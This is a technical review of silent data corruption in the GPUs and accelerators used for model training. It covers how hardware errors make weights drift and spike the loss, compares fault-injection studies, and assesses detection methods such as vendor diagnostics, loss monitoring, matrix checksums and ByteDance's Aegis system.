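Without overwriting, the loss on every defective machine was indistinguishable from the loss on the healthy one throughout 2,500 steps of pretraining (the initial training on general text), but the weights steadily diverged. On machine 10, errors regularly disturbed both the layer outputs and the gradients, yet the loss did not spike during pretraining or later fine-tuning. An engineer watching the loss would have had no reason to suspect the machine. Lei and colleagues likewise found that most incidents at ByteDance caused no visible failure.

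Machine 13 made no errors that affected the weights until about step 450, but its weights then drifted quickly from those of a healthy machine. The weights on most of the defective machines drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors millions of times as often as others.

The worst machines did not drift much faster than the others, so the drift does not seem to be simply the sum of the hardware's errors. Ma and colleagues suggest that a hardware error only moves training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then makes the paths diverge. The loss surface is the loss plotted as height over the space of the model's weights, and training moves downhill on it. Where the surface curves sharply, two nearby points can have quite different slopes, so a small gap between two models grows even without further hardware errors.

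Experiments on healthy hardware support this explanation. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a small image-recognition network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different minima, or low points in the landscape. The distance between the copies grew at almost the same rate regardless of the size of the initial change, much as it did on Amazon's machines.

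Kwok and colleagues checked that the minima were separate by mixing the weights of the two trained networks in different proportions, and found that the loss rose between them. Ma and colleagues inferred different minima from the distance between the weights, which is weaker evidence. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned language models, they found little or no correlation between that distance and how much the loss rose.

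The timing of an error also matters. In the image network, the same small changes had much less effect once even 0.5% of training was complete. Ma and colleagues ran only the first 2,500 steps of a 100,000-step schedule, so all their pretraining results come from early training. An isolated error late in a long run might be much less likely to send the model to a different minimum.

### Comparison with a new random seed

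Training runs on healthy machines also produce different models if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the training examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares this with the effect of multiplying one weight by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the training data, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of test examples on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the altered weight had much less effect than a new seed.

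Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison for hardware errors by fine-tuning the language model Mistral-7B, or training it further, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned it once on each defective machine and twice on healthy hardware, the second time with a new random seed. They measured disagreement, the share of test questions on which a model's answer differed from the first healthy run's.

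| Task | Accuracy on healthy hardware | Disagreement with a new seed | Disagreement on defective machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.79% | 6.70% | 0 to 6.23%, and one at 100% |
| MathQA | 37.22% | 56.75% | 0 to 42.24% |
| ScienceQA | 84.17% | 14.57% | 0 to 21.49% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.80% | 18.70% | 0 to 17.40% |
| BoolQ | 90.06% | 5.26% | 0 to 4.10% |
| RACE | 87.47% | 9.95% | 0 to 6.95%, and one at 100% |

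In 28 of the 90 runs on defective machines, the answers were identical to the healthy run's. Machines 2 and 12 gave the same answers as healthy hardware on all six tasks, although both had produced wrong gradients in the second experiment.

Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption changed the answers no more than a new seed did. Excluding the two runs with 100% disagreement, this holds for five of the tasks but not for ScienceQA, where disagreement on six machines exceeded the new seed's 14.57%. One extra seed is a weak basis for comparison, though, because another might have changed more answers.

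On ScienceQA, all nine machines whose answers differed from the healthy run's scored higher than it did, up to 88.31%, and the new seed scored 87.90%. The first healthy run was apparently slightly unlucky, and almost any disturbance led to a better score. Drift in the weights is therefore a poor measure of damage, because a model's weights can end up far from those of the original run and the model can still perform just as well.

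### Fine-tuning runs that spiked

On CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension, the loss spiked on machines 4, 6 and 7. Machines 4 and 7 spiked mid-training, recovered, and ended with 90.32% accuracy. Machine 6 spiked near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong. It also scored zero on RACE, another reading test. Even random guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers.

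Earlier measurements gave no warning that machine 6 would do the most damage:

| Machine | Wrong values per billion in attention output | Worst gradient error | CosmosQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28,900,000 | 5.1% | 90.61% |
| 10 | 4,780,000 | 1.0% | 89.97% |
| 1 | 15,500 | 3.7% | 90.53% |
| 7 | 2,130 | 0.8% | 90.32%, after a spike |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.9% | 90.32%, after a spike |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 0% |
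| 14 | 0.06 | 3.7% | 89.74% |

The first two measurements come from pretraining a different model, so machine 6 may have made larger or more frequent errors during fine-tuning. But the same machine trained normally on the other four tasks. Xia and colleagues note that the largest immediate error is not necessarily the most harmful, since some errors fade while others bias later updates. Chance timing also matters, and the model might have recovered as the other two did if the spike on machine 6 had come earlier.

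### Which training settings make corruption harmful

Three of the four researchers continued this work in the journal *IEEE Micro*, using the 12 defective Amazon machines. They suspected that corruption does more harm when training is already unstable. To test this, they varied the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, and $\beta_2$, Adam's decay factor for squared gradients. High values of either can make training unstable.

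The standard model had 24 layers, represented each token with 2,304 values, and trained for 5,000 steps on batches of 512 text sequences. The researchers counted a machine as significantly worse if its final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy machine's.

| Starting point | Learning rate | $\beta_2$ | Healthy loss | Worst defective machine | Machines significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
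| New model | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.6745 | +0.17% | 0 |
| New model | 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.6350 | +0.32% | 0 |
| New model | 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.6133 | Diverged | 5 |
| New model | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.7042 | +0.27% | 0 |
| New model | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.7578 | +3.08% | 6 |
| Checkpoint at step 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.6071 | +0.05% | 0 |
| Checkpoint at step 3,000 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 2.6854 | +1.21% | 5 |

At the standard settings, the defective machines did about as well as the healthy one, and some did better. With ten times the learning rate, five were significantly worse, and training on one diverged after a loss spike at around step 2,000. On healthy hardware, that learning rate gave the lowest loss of any setting for a new model. A company that tunes its settings on healthy machines could therefore choose settings that leave little margin for hardware errors.

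The runs from checkpoints separate the effect of early training from that of the learning rate. Training normally begins with a warm-up, here 1,750 steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value. When the researchers started from a healthy checkpoint saved after the warm-up, the high learning rate caused no significant harm over the next 4,000 steps. This agrees with the finding that small disturbances matter most early in training.

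Defective machines can still disrupt later training. From the checkpoint at step 3,000, training was stable on healthy hardware, but the loss spiked on many defective machines, and five ended significantly worse. The researchers suspect that the higher $\beta_2$ had led the model into a sharply curved part of the loss surface.

Because healthy machines all give identical results, each setting has only one healthy run for comparison. At an unstable setting, a healthy run with a new seed might also have spiked or ended with a higher loss. The defective machines did worse than the one healthy run, but the results don't show how much of the gap exceeds the normal variation between seeds.

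The researchers trained larger models of three sizes at stable settings, and the final loss on most machines stayed within 0.13% of the healthy value. The exception was the machine that produced NaN on the model with 6,144 values per token. In that run, gradients spiked and the loss rose slowly before the first NaN. Skipping every step that contained a NaN didn't prevent the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps.

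The researchers tested fixed and adaptive limits on individual gradient entries. With the high learning rate, a fixed limit of 0.0002 prevented divergence and removed the gap between machines, but it raised the healthy machine's loss by 2.2%. An adaptive limit, which capped each entry at ten times its recent typical size, worked better. It raised the healthy machine's loss by only 0.6% and left one machine significantly worse instead of five.

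### Single machines, short runs and the effect of measuring

In both studies, each model trained entirely on one machine. Averaging with healthy replicas should make loss spikes less likely in a large run, but it might not prevent drift if even a tiny error can change the path training takes. Ma and colleagues did not test runs across several machines, partly because each machine produced different errors and they would have had to repeat the experiments for many combinations of machines.

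The short runs leave the risk of late loss spikes largely untested. Ma and colleagues saw no spikes in pretraining, but they acknowledge that 2,500 steps may have been too few, or the model too small. The follow-up used a smaller model and did see spikes, mostly at unstable settings, so the first study's lack of spikes does not show that pretraining is safe.

Measuring the errors also made them less frequent. Machine 14 rarely made errors over about 4,000 steps when the team compared every block, but its gradient was wrong at every step when they overwrote only the weights. Ma and colleagues explain that the frequent comparisons left the accelerators idle more often, and that lightly loaded chips make fewer errors. The second experiment also did about 32 times as much calculation per step, with twice as many layers and 16 times as many sequences, which created more opportunities for errors.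 The extra calculation probably explains only part of such a large difference.

The error rates for single layers therefore probably underestimate those in ordinary training. Overwriting the weights after each step also interrupts the accelerators, though less often, so the gradient errors may be underestimated too. The researchers had no physical access to the machines and could not check how the load affected individual components.

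## Experiments that inject faults deliberately

Fault injection lets researchers choose which calculation goes wrong, by how much, at which step and for how long. They can then change one of these and repeat the run, whereas researchers who study defective machines have to work with whatever errors those machines make. But fault injection requires researchers to assume what a real fault looks like, and different teams have made quite different assumptions.

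### Where researchers put the error

Simulating the chip's circuits is the most faithful method, but it is far too slow for training. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (Yi He, 2023) estimates that a million such experiments on one small image-recognition network would take 46,000 years on eight processor threads. The dissertation describes a faster method based on NVDLA, an NVIDIA accelerator with a public design. For each kind of flip-flop (a circuit element that stores one bit), it works out how a flipped bit would change a layer's output, so that ordinary training software can make the same change. In 40,000 circuit simulations, about 11,000 faults affected the output, and the faster method correctly predicted the resulting errors each time.

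This allowed more than 2.9 million experiments on Google's TPUs, each flipping one bit for one clock cycle. The results, which also appeared at a computer architecture conference in 2023, were the first detailed account of how faults in a chip's logic affect training.

Later teams injected faults at other levels. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped a bit in a number just before a GPU's matrix-multiply instruction read it, then restored the original so that the error affected only that calculation. Xia and colleagues altered the finished outputs of individual operations. Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, collected more than 6,000 error patterns, and replayed them during training.

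| Study | Injected error | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Yi He | One flipped bit, once per run | Image, translation and maze-solving networks on eight devices |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | One chosen bit in matrix-multiply inputs, repeatedly | LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, on one GPU |
| Xia and colleagues | Four random bits in each of 10 to 100,000 values, repeatedly | Language models with 124 million to about a billion weights |
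| Tyagi and colleagues | Simulated patterns of a permanent fault, in 0.1% to 100% of steps | GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million weights, on 16 GPUs |

### How often the faults did harm

A single flipped bit usually had no noticeable effect. Depending on the network, 82.3% to 90.3% of Yi He's fault-injected runs ended with about the same accuracy as a healthy run. Most of these were slightly more accurate than the healthy run, much like the ScienceQA results from Amazon's defective machines.

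Recurring faults were worse. Tyagi and colleagues completed 7,664 training runs, and 57% to 76% of them, depending on the model and number format, ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) within 1% of the healthy value. They saw no effect when the fault occurred in up to 1% of steps, but they saw one at 5% and above. Even when it occurred in every step, the median run in the 16-bit format FP16 ended with a perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 on healthy hardware, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192 or higher.

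Altenbernd and colleagues similarly found that the damage depended on how often faults occurred. They repeatedly flipped the same exponent bit in one backward-pass kernel while training a 60-million-weight model. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, and 4.33 with a fault in one step in a hundred. At one step in a thousand, or about one fault in the whole run, the loss was again 4.30.

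In *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) injected transient faults into the forward pass, the gradients and the optimizer state. Tyagi and colleagues put that campaign at more than 300,000 runs and 5,000 hours, or about a minute per run. Tyagi and colleagues' own runs averaged an hour and a half. One-minute runs can cover far more combinations of fault location and timing, but they can hardly show a model getting gradually worse over thousands of steps.

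The number format also made a difference. For the smaller GPT-2 model, the outcomes were:

| Format | Perplexity within 1% | Finished, but perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because the FP8 runs that survived varied least. Ranking the formats by the share of unharmed runs reverses the order. Which ranking matters depends on whether an operator worries more about crashes, which waste time but are easy to notice, or about runs that finish with a worse model, which may go unnoticed.

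### Which bits and which stage matter

In tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, only flips in the exponent bits, not the sign or fraction, had a measurable effect on the loss. Flipping exponent bit 3 or 4 (with 7 the highest) raised the loss, and flipping bit 5, 6 or 7 produced NaN. Similarly, Yi He found that the flip-flops holding the top two exponent bits made up 5.5% of the total but caused 32% to 44% of the bad outcomes.

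The backward pass was much more sensitive to faults than the forward pass. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but some backward-pass faults raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity, which forward-pass faults never did. In one forward kernel, which apparently computes attention scores, flipped bits produced scores as high as 3 × 10²⁰, yet the loss after 1,000 steps was close to normal. The weights drifted from those of the healthy run in every case, even when the loss was normal.

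Part of the reason may be that gradients are small numbers. A gradient entry of 0.00001 has the exponent bits 01101110. Bit 4 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the entry by 65,536 and gives about 0.66. In a number close to 1, bit 4 is already 1, so the same flip divides the number by 65,536. Xia and colleagues point out that an enlarged gradient distorts the update that all replicas share, while a shrunken one just contributes almost nothing to it.

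To protect the backward pass, the TrainSDC method multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ beforehand, which scales every gradient by the same factor, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before clipping. The update stays the same, but most flips in the middle exponent bits shrink a gradient instead of enlarging it.

Tyagi and colleagues got a different result for the forward pass. At the same fault rate, corrupting either a layer's forward output or the gradient it passes back to the previous layer crashed about 60% of runs. Corrupting the weight gradients did little damage, which they attribute to the optimizer's running averages and to averaging across GPUs.

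Averaging can't be the whole explanation because, at least in plain data parallelism, all three kinds of error are averaged before they reach the other replicas. How far the error spreads before averaging seems more important. A wrong weight gradient affects only the entries that the chip miscalculated, while a wrong layer output feeds into every later layer. The size of the corrupted area could also explain the disagreement about the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues changed the inputs of a single thread position on the GPU, while the patterns from the H100 simulation could cover a whole patch or row of a matrix.

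### Errors that fade and errors that last

Xia and colleagues recorded the largest rise in the loss during a run and the rise that remained at the end. The two measures gave different rankings because of how attention works. The model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares queries with keys to decide how much weight each token gives to every other, then uses these weights to average the values.

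Errors in the values and feed-forward blocks caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss. These jumps mostly faded, because later layers rescaled the oversized numbers and later steps corrected the weights. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest increase by the end. The attention weights always add up to 1, so even a badly wrong query cannot produce a huge output. Such a query makes the model attend to the wrong tokens, and the model then learns from the result.

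The pattern held when the researchers injected faults a tenth as often, in another layer, or into a fixed share of each output. But the runs ended only 800 to 950 steps after injection could begin, and the faults continued until then, so the experiment doesn't show whether the damage would have lasted through a full training run.

Yi He followed single faults for longer and found four kinds of delayed damage. In one, which engineers later saw in real data centers, accuracy declined over 10 to 100 steps and then stayed low. In another, accuracy looked normal on the training data but fell on test data, because the faulty value was in a running average that the network used only during testing.

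Delayed damage occurred only when the running averages in the optimizer or a normalization layer contained an abnormally large value, which always appeared within two steps of the fault. With a decay factor of 0.9999, which some companies use, an average of 10¹⁹ would take about 440,000 steps just to fall to 1. Language-model training is less vulnerable because gradient clipping normally keeps such values out of the optimizer and the usual normalization layers have no running averages.

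### Repeating the corrupted step

Because the damage became detectable so soon, Yi He proposed repeating the last two training steps whenever a running average exceeded a calculated limit. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat only the latest step, after an unusual jump in the size of the weight updates. They tested this over 10,000 steps, injecting a fault about once every 100 steps into the two backward kernels where faults had done the most harm. Each fault lasted one to five steps.

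| Model size | Loss on healthy hardware | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Healthy models had reached the same losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so these increases are larger than they look. Each fault therefore set training back about 30 to 40 steps, and repeating the faulty step recovered practically all of that progress.

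Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on two larger models, injecting a fault in nearly every training step. TrainSDC calculates queries and keys twice, checks for sudden changes in the size of the numbers in selected layers, and repeats a step if either check fails. When each fault corrupted ten values, the final loss of the unprotected models was higher than in healthy runs, by 0.017 for a Llama model with about a billion weights and by 0.023 for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, both unprotected models diverged. With TrainSDC, the final loss stayed within 0.001 of the healthy value in all four cases.

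Enlarging the gradients provided most of the benefit against the smaller faults. On its own, it cut the Llama model's increase from 0.017 to 0.0003, while checking only the queries and keys left the increase at almost 0.017. Errors in the queries and keys may last the longest, but enlarged gradients did most of the damage in this test. Against the larger faults, the gradient method failed on its own, and the model needed all three protections.

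Both teams switched the fault off while repeating a step. That's reasonable for a transient fault, but a defective GPU may well make the same mistake again, so repeating the calculation on a different GPU would be safer.

### What a broken circuit produces

All these results depend on whether the injected errors resemble real ones. To study this question, Tung and colleagues ran more than three million simulator-hours on a model of a data-center GPU's individual logic gates. The model included only two of the GPU's many multiprocessors, the units that carry out calculations. In each simulation, they held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 while the simulated chip ran one of 63 small programs. About 25,000 simulations ended in silent corruption, producing 600 million wrong values in total.

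| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.01% |

When the wrong value was an ordinary number, exactly one bit had flipped in less than 40% of cases. On Alibaba's CPUs, the share was 72% to 98%. The lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least, probably because the circuits that handle exponents are simpler.

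Errors also came in groups. A GPU runs threads in batches of 32, and many threads share circuits, so wrong values often recurred at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth position. Faults in control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output, mostly by replacing values with zeros. Faults in the arithmetic circuits affected fewer values, but these circuits take up most of the chip.

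Tung and colleagues therefore advise against injecting single, uniformly random bit flips. In bfloat16, half of these flips hit the exponent, which makes extreme errors too common. Xia and colleagues made four random flips in each value, which has the same problem. In a 16-bit number, four flips include the top exponent bit a quarter of the time, so 94% of their faults, which each change ten values, would contain at least one such flip. *ATTNChecker* (2025) goes further and injects only infinities, NaN and nearly infinite values into attention, which can leave a model unable to train. Isolated flips are also too mild in one respect, because they leave out the large blocks of zeros and the regular patterns. Even the GPT-2 experiments, which replay simulated patterns, give more weight to single-bit flips than to multi-bit ones.

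The simulation has two weaknesses. Many of the zeros appeared because a faulty control circuit never wrote a result and the output memory had started as zeros. In real training, that memory would often hold numbers from an earlier calculation. The simulation also covered only permanently stuck points. Tung and colleagues expect slow signals to produce similar patterns, because errors travel through the same circuits, but they didn't simulate any.

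The 1% figure is a share of wrong values, not of faults. The average corrupted output contained about 24,000 wrong values, and a check for infinities and NaN needs only one NaN to raise an alarm. Such a check could therefore catch considerably more than 1% of faults, although the paper concludes that it may catch only a small part of silent corruption.

### Small errors in many values

Zheng and colleagues tested frequent, small errors. During training, they randomly selected 10% of the values in the model's calculations and changed them by 1% in one run and 10% in another. At first the loss differed from that of an unmodified run by less than 0.1 (under 5%), and the difference became harder to see over the next several thousand steps.

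Changing a tenth of the values by 10% gives an error of about 3% of an output's norm, and changing them by 1% gives 0.3%. The worst gradient errors on Amazon's defective machines covered a similar range, from practically zero to 5.1%. The result also agrees with the finding that flipped fraction bits do little harm. A 10% change is smaller than the change from flipping any exponent bit, which at least doubles or halves the number.

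This result is stronger evidence that the loss is a poor way to detect corruption than that the model was unharmed. In the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, a difference of 0.1 in the loss corresponded to thousands of training steps. Random changes may also cancel out in a way that errors from a hardware defect do not.

### Comparison with defective machines

The most important finding from both injected and real faults is that the weights can drift far from those of a healthy run while the loss looks normal. In both cases, early errors also tend to do more damage. Tyagi and colleagues saw the widest range of outcomes when faults began at step 2,571, the earliest of three starting points, and the Amazon researchers found that a high learning rate was dangerous mainly early in training. However, a late error leaves less time to recover. In Yi He's experiments, most of the slight losses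 of accuracy came from late faults, and extending training by 17% nearly eliminated those losses.

The two studies disagree about how drift depends on the number of errors. On Amazon's machines, the speed of the drift had little to do with how often a machine erred. Tyagi and colleagues report almost no drift when the fault struck in 0.5% of steps or fewer, and steady growth from 1%. The drift they saw at low fault rates might still be as large as Amazon's and look negligible only beside that of a badly corrupted run, but the two results are hard to reconcile fully.

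Injected faults also crash training much more often than naturally faulty machines do. Between 17% and 42% of the smaller GPT-2 runs crashed, while none of the 15 machines that Ma and colleagues tested at Amazon visibly disturbed the pretraining loss. The Amazon runs were short, and most of the machines made small errors, whereas the GPT-2 experiments included faults that occurred in every step.

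The injection studies may also target operations where real faults are uncommon. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors only into bfloat16 matrix multiplication, but all four ByteDance GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested in several formats performed that operation correctly. Ma and colleagues had little success catching errors with a check designed for matrix multiplication, which suggests that the faults in Amazon's machines were mostly elsewhere. The faulty matrix circuit in unit 94 shows that such defects exist, but they may be a minority.

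Injection software also usually decides at random when a fault strikes, so it doesn't reproduce the way a real defect responds to the data.

Most of the injected errors were large and frequent. The lowest error rates that clearly raised the loss were one step in 100 for Altenbernd and colleagues and one in 20 for Tyagi and colleagues. Google's confirmed rate for Gemini 2.5 was about one step in 6,700, though the true rate may be higher. Some of Amazon's machines computed a wrong gradient at every step, but their errors were small.

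## How well detection systems find faulty GPUs

Engineers often rate a detector by its recall, the share of faulty GPUs that it finds. Calculating recall requires a list of faulty GPUs, which can include only those that some method has caught. Published recall figures therefore depend on how each team compiled its list as well as on how good the detector is.

### Offline diagnostics

When engineers suspect a GPU, they usually stop using it for training and run the manufacturer's diagnostic software. NVIDIA's version, Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), typically takes several hours per GPU. Three ByteDance papers report very different recall for vendor tools:

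| Paper | Recall | GPUs on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 70% | Faulty GPUs in production, number not given |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30% | GPUs confirmed by replaying training workloads |
| Lei and colleagues | 25% (2 of 8) | GPUs that passed stress tests and later corrupted training |

Lei and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and the 70% recall mainly to earlier stress tests, which had already removed the GPUs that were easy to catch. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a tool with 70% recall would find two or fewer of eight faulty GPUs only about 1% of the time.

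Suppose a test catches 70 of 100 faulty GPUs and the other 30 enter service. If each GPU always passed or always failed, repeating the test would find none of the 30, and its measured recall would drop to zero. Real faults come and go and often get worse, so a second test finds some of them. At a recall of 25%, it would find seven or eight of the 30, for a total of about 78 of the 100.

The 30% figure fits this explanation too. Three-quarters of the cases that Zheng and colleagues dated appeared after burn-in, so most of the GPUs had probably passed at least one round of testing. The tools may also have differed, since one of the eight machines in the smallest sample seems to have used AMD chips.

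Other stress tests did little better on the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues had confirmed were faulty. GPU-Burn, which keeps the chip busy with matrix multiplications, found 20% of them, and PEPPA-X, which searches for the inputs most likely to expose an error, found 37.5%.

ByteRobust, Wan and colleagues' system for managing training failures, includes a test that is closer to real training. Each machine loads the same weights into a reference model and runs one training step on a fixed input, and the software compares the outputs bit for bit. Because the test runs only one step, a GPU with an intermittent fault that affects one run in 50, like the one ByteDance saw with nanoGPT, would pass 98% of the time.

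Diagnostics can also cause problems. False alarms from EUD led ByteDance to remove healthy machines, and in one case the tool changed a GPU's clock settings and slowed training.

### Meta's fleet-wide detectors

Repeated testing can catch GPUs that fail after they enter service, but it takes time to cover a fleet. By 2025, Meta's maintenance testing tool, Fleetscanner, covered the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, compared with the five to six months reported in Meta's 2022 paper. A chip that became faulty at a random moment would still wait three to four weeks on average for its next test.

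Ripple, Meta's tool for running short tests alongside normal work, covers the fleet within days. According to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*, Meta found that maintenance tests eventually cover more, but tests during production reach good coverage much sooner.

Long training runs make scheduled testing harder. Ma and colleagues explain that Amazon can test a machine only when no customer is using it. A machine that becomes faulty during a run of several months could therefore corrupt data until the run ends.

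Meta's third system, Hardware Sentinel, looks for cores where program errors are unusually common and needs no test programs. Meta says it outperforms the company's testing-based methods by 41%, but this relative figure doesn't show what share of defective chips it finds.

When Zheng and colleagues tried the method on GPUs, it flagged only 17.5% of the confirmed cases and never identified which GPU was at fault. They explain that by the time a GPU's logs look abnormal, it is too late. The method may work better on CPUs because a wrong value in ordinary software often ends up as an invalid memory address and causes a crash. GPU training is mostly arithmetic, where a wrong value is usually still a valid number and so doesn't cause a crash.

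### Alarms based on the loss and gradient norm

Monitoring the training run itself adds almost no overhead. ByteRobust flags NaN values and fivefold increases in the loss or gradient norm. These checks catch only drastic errors. Even the worst gradient error on Amazon's defective machines changed the norm by at most 5.1%.

In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the loss and gradient norm revealed 25% of the confirmed faulty GPUs. The researchers also altered values during training and measured how many of these injected faults each method detected:

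| What the method monitors | Faults detected | Average delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 16% | 127 steps | None |
| Gradient norm | 17% | 109 steps | None |
| Running averages in the optimizer and normalization layers | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| Every intermediate result | 100% | None | More than 1,000% |

Yi He's method, based on the optimizer's running averages, found half of the confirmed faulty GPUs. It works better than watching the loss because a large error can enter those averages well before it visibly affects the model's predictions.

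The delay also makes recovery harder. Wan and colleagues mention 100 steps as a common interval between checkpoints. If an error first appears in the loss 127 steps after it occurs, the system has already saved at least one checkpoint containing it.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

A checksum can reveal an error right after the calculation, without repeating all of it. For matrices $A$ and $B$, the method relies on the identity

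$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by this column adds up each of its rows. For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 41 and 93. The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by the vector of these two sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU calculates 58 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to 101 instead of 93, which reveals the error. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check needs less than 0.1% as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

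*V-ABFT* (2026) describes a second checksum that shows where the error is. This weighted sum multiplies each entry in a row by its column number before adding. In the example, the plain sum is too high by 8 and the weighted sum by 16. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the error is in the second column, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it. This works if only one entry in the row is wrong. With the plain sum alone, two errors that cancel each other would go unnoticed.

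The two sides of the identity rarely match exactly, even on healthy hardware, because computers round after each operation. The software therefore needs a tolerance high enough that ordinary rounding doesn't trigger alarms, but low enough that the check still catches real errors.

Ma and colleagues used a tolerance proportional to $ku$, where $k$ is the number of products in each sum and $u$ is the relative size of the rounding error. The formula behind it holds only when $ku$ is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, $ku$ is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers, 4 with FP16 and 32 with bfloat16. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out that above 0.01 the tolerance is undefined, not merely too cautious. When the Amazon team tried the check in bfloat16, it raised alarms on healthy machines.

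The team therefore tested the checksum on a small model trained with 32-bit numbers. The check often reported errors on machine 14 but few or none on the other defective machines. Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors on those machines may have been too small to exceed the tolerance, that the extra work for the checksum may have reduced the load on the chip and made errors less frequent, or that the errors may have occurred outside matrix multiplication.

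The switch to 32-bit numbers may also have affected the result, since ByteDance's defective GPUs made errors in some number formats but not others. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well a checksum would work in bfloat16 with a suitable tolerance.

One way to find such a tolerance is to measure rounding errors instead of relying on a formula. *Calibrating the Checksum* collected about 80 million checksum differences from error-free bfloat16 multiplications. It fitted a statistical distribution to them and chose a tolerance that only one in a million correct multiplications should exceed. That rate is still too high for a large run. If 10,000 GPUs each did 1,000 multiplications per step, they would raise about ten false alarms every step.

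### How Aegis checks and confirms errors

ByteDance's Aegis, whose 18 confirmed incidents gave one of the corruption rates discussed earlier, uses a more precise checksum and confirms each suspected error before reporting it. The matrix circuits in modern GPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers, add the products in 32-bit precision, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. An ordinary checksum adds up the rounded results, but Aegis adds up the 32-bit results before the final rounding, so there is much less rounding noise to hide an error.

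To measure the benefit, Lei and colleagues injected errors of different sizes. When an error was as large as the typical 32-bit checksum difference on healthy hardware, the 32-bit checksum detected it 98% of the time and the bfloat16 checksum never did. The bfloat16 checksum reached the same detection rate only when errors were about 10,000 times as large, and in production it never led the engineers to a faulty GPU. The 32-bit checksum still cannot detect errors that happen afterward, during the final rounding or when the GPU writes the result to memory.

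Aegis uses a different identity for attention. Let $P$ be the matrix of attention weights, $dO$ the gradient arriving from the attention output, and $dV$ the gradient for the values. The backward pass calculates $dV = P^\top dO$. Each row of $P$ adds up to 1, so

$$\mathbf{1}^\top dV = (P\mathbf{1})^\top dO = \mathbf{1}^\top dO.$$

Each column of $dV$ must therefore have the same total as the corresponding column of $dO$. This comparison covers several earlier operations, because an error in any of them can leave a row of $P$ with the wrong sum. But attention weights add up to 1 for any queries and keys, so the check cannot detect a query that was already wrong before the attention operation. Aegis has to catch such an error with its other checks.

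The other kind of check compares results that training already computes twice. To save memory, many systems discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. Aegis combines the bits of all the values in each version into a short fingerprint, then checks that the two fingerprints match exactly. Any single flipped bit changes the fingerprint, although two flips at the same bit position would cancel. This method covers normalization and other operations for which Aegis has no checksum.

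When a checksum difference exceeds the tolerance in the forward pass, Aegis saves the row of the input matrix with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of the output. The weights are still in memory, so it does not need to copy them. It adds the check to a queue, and training continues. GPUs often wait for data from another pipeline stage, and they use these pauses to recompute the saved output rows. Aegis reports corruption only if the new result differs from the saved one. It also doubles the tolerance after an alarm and lowers it again when no more alarms follow, which prevents ordinary changes in the size of the numbers from filling the queue.

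On clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs, the basic version slowed training by about 1.6% on average. A version that also checked the gradients of the weights slowed it by about 2.4%. In production, ByteDance reduced the slowdown to 0.86% by applying the checksums to only a sample of calculations.

Lei and colleagues ran a training task ten times on each of the eight faulty machines that the vendor's tests had mostly missed, and Aegis detected all eight. No single kind of check found every machine. Two machines triggered only one of the four kinds, so removing any check could lower recall.

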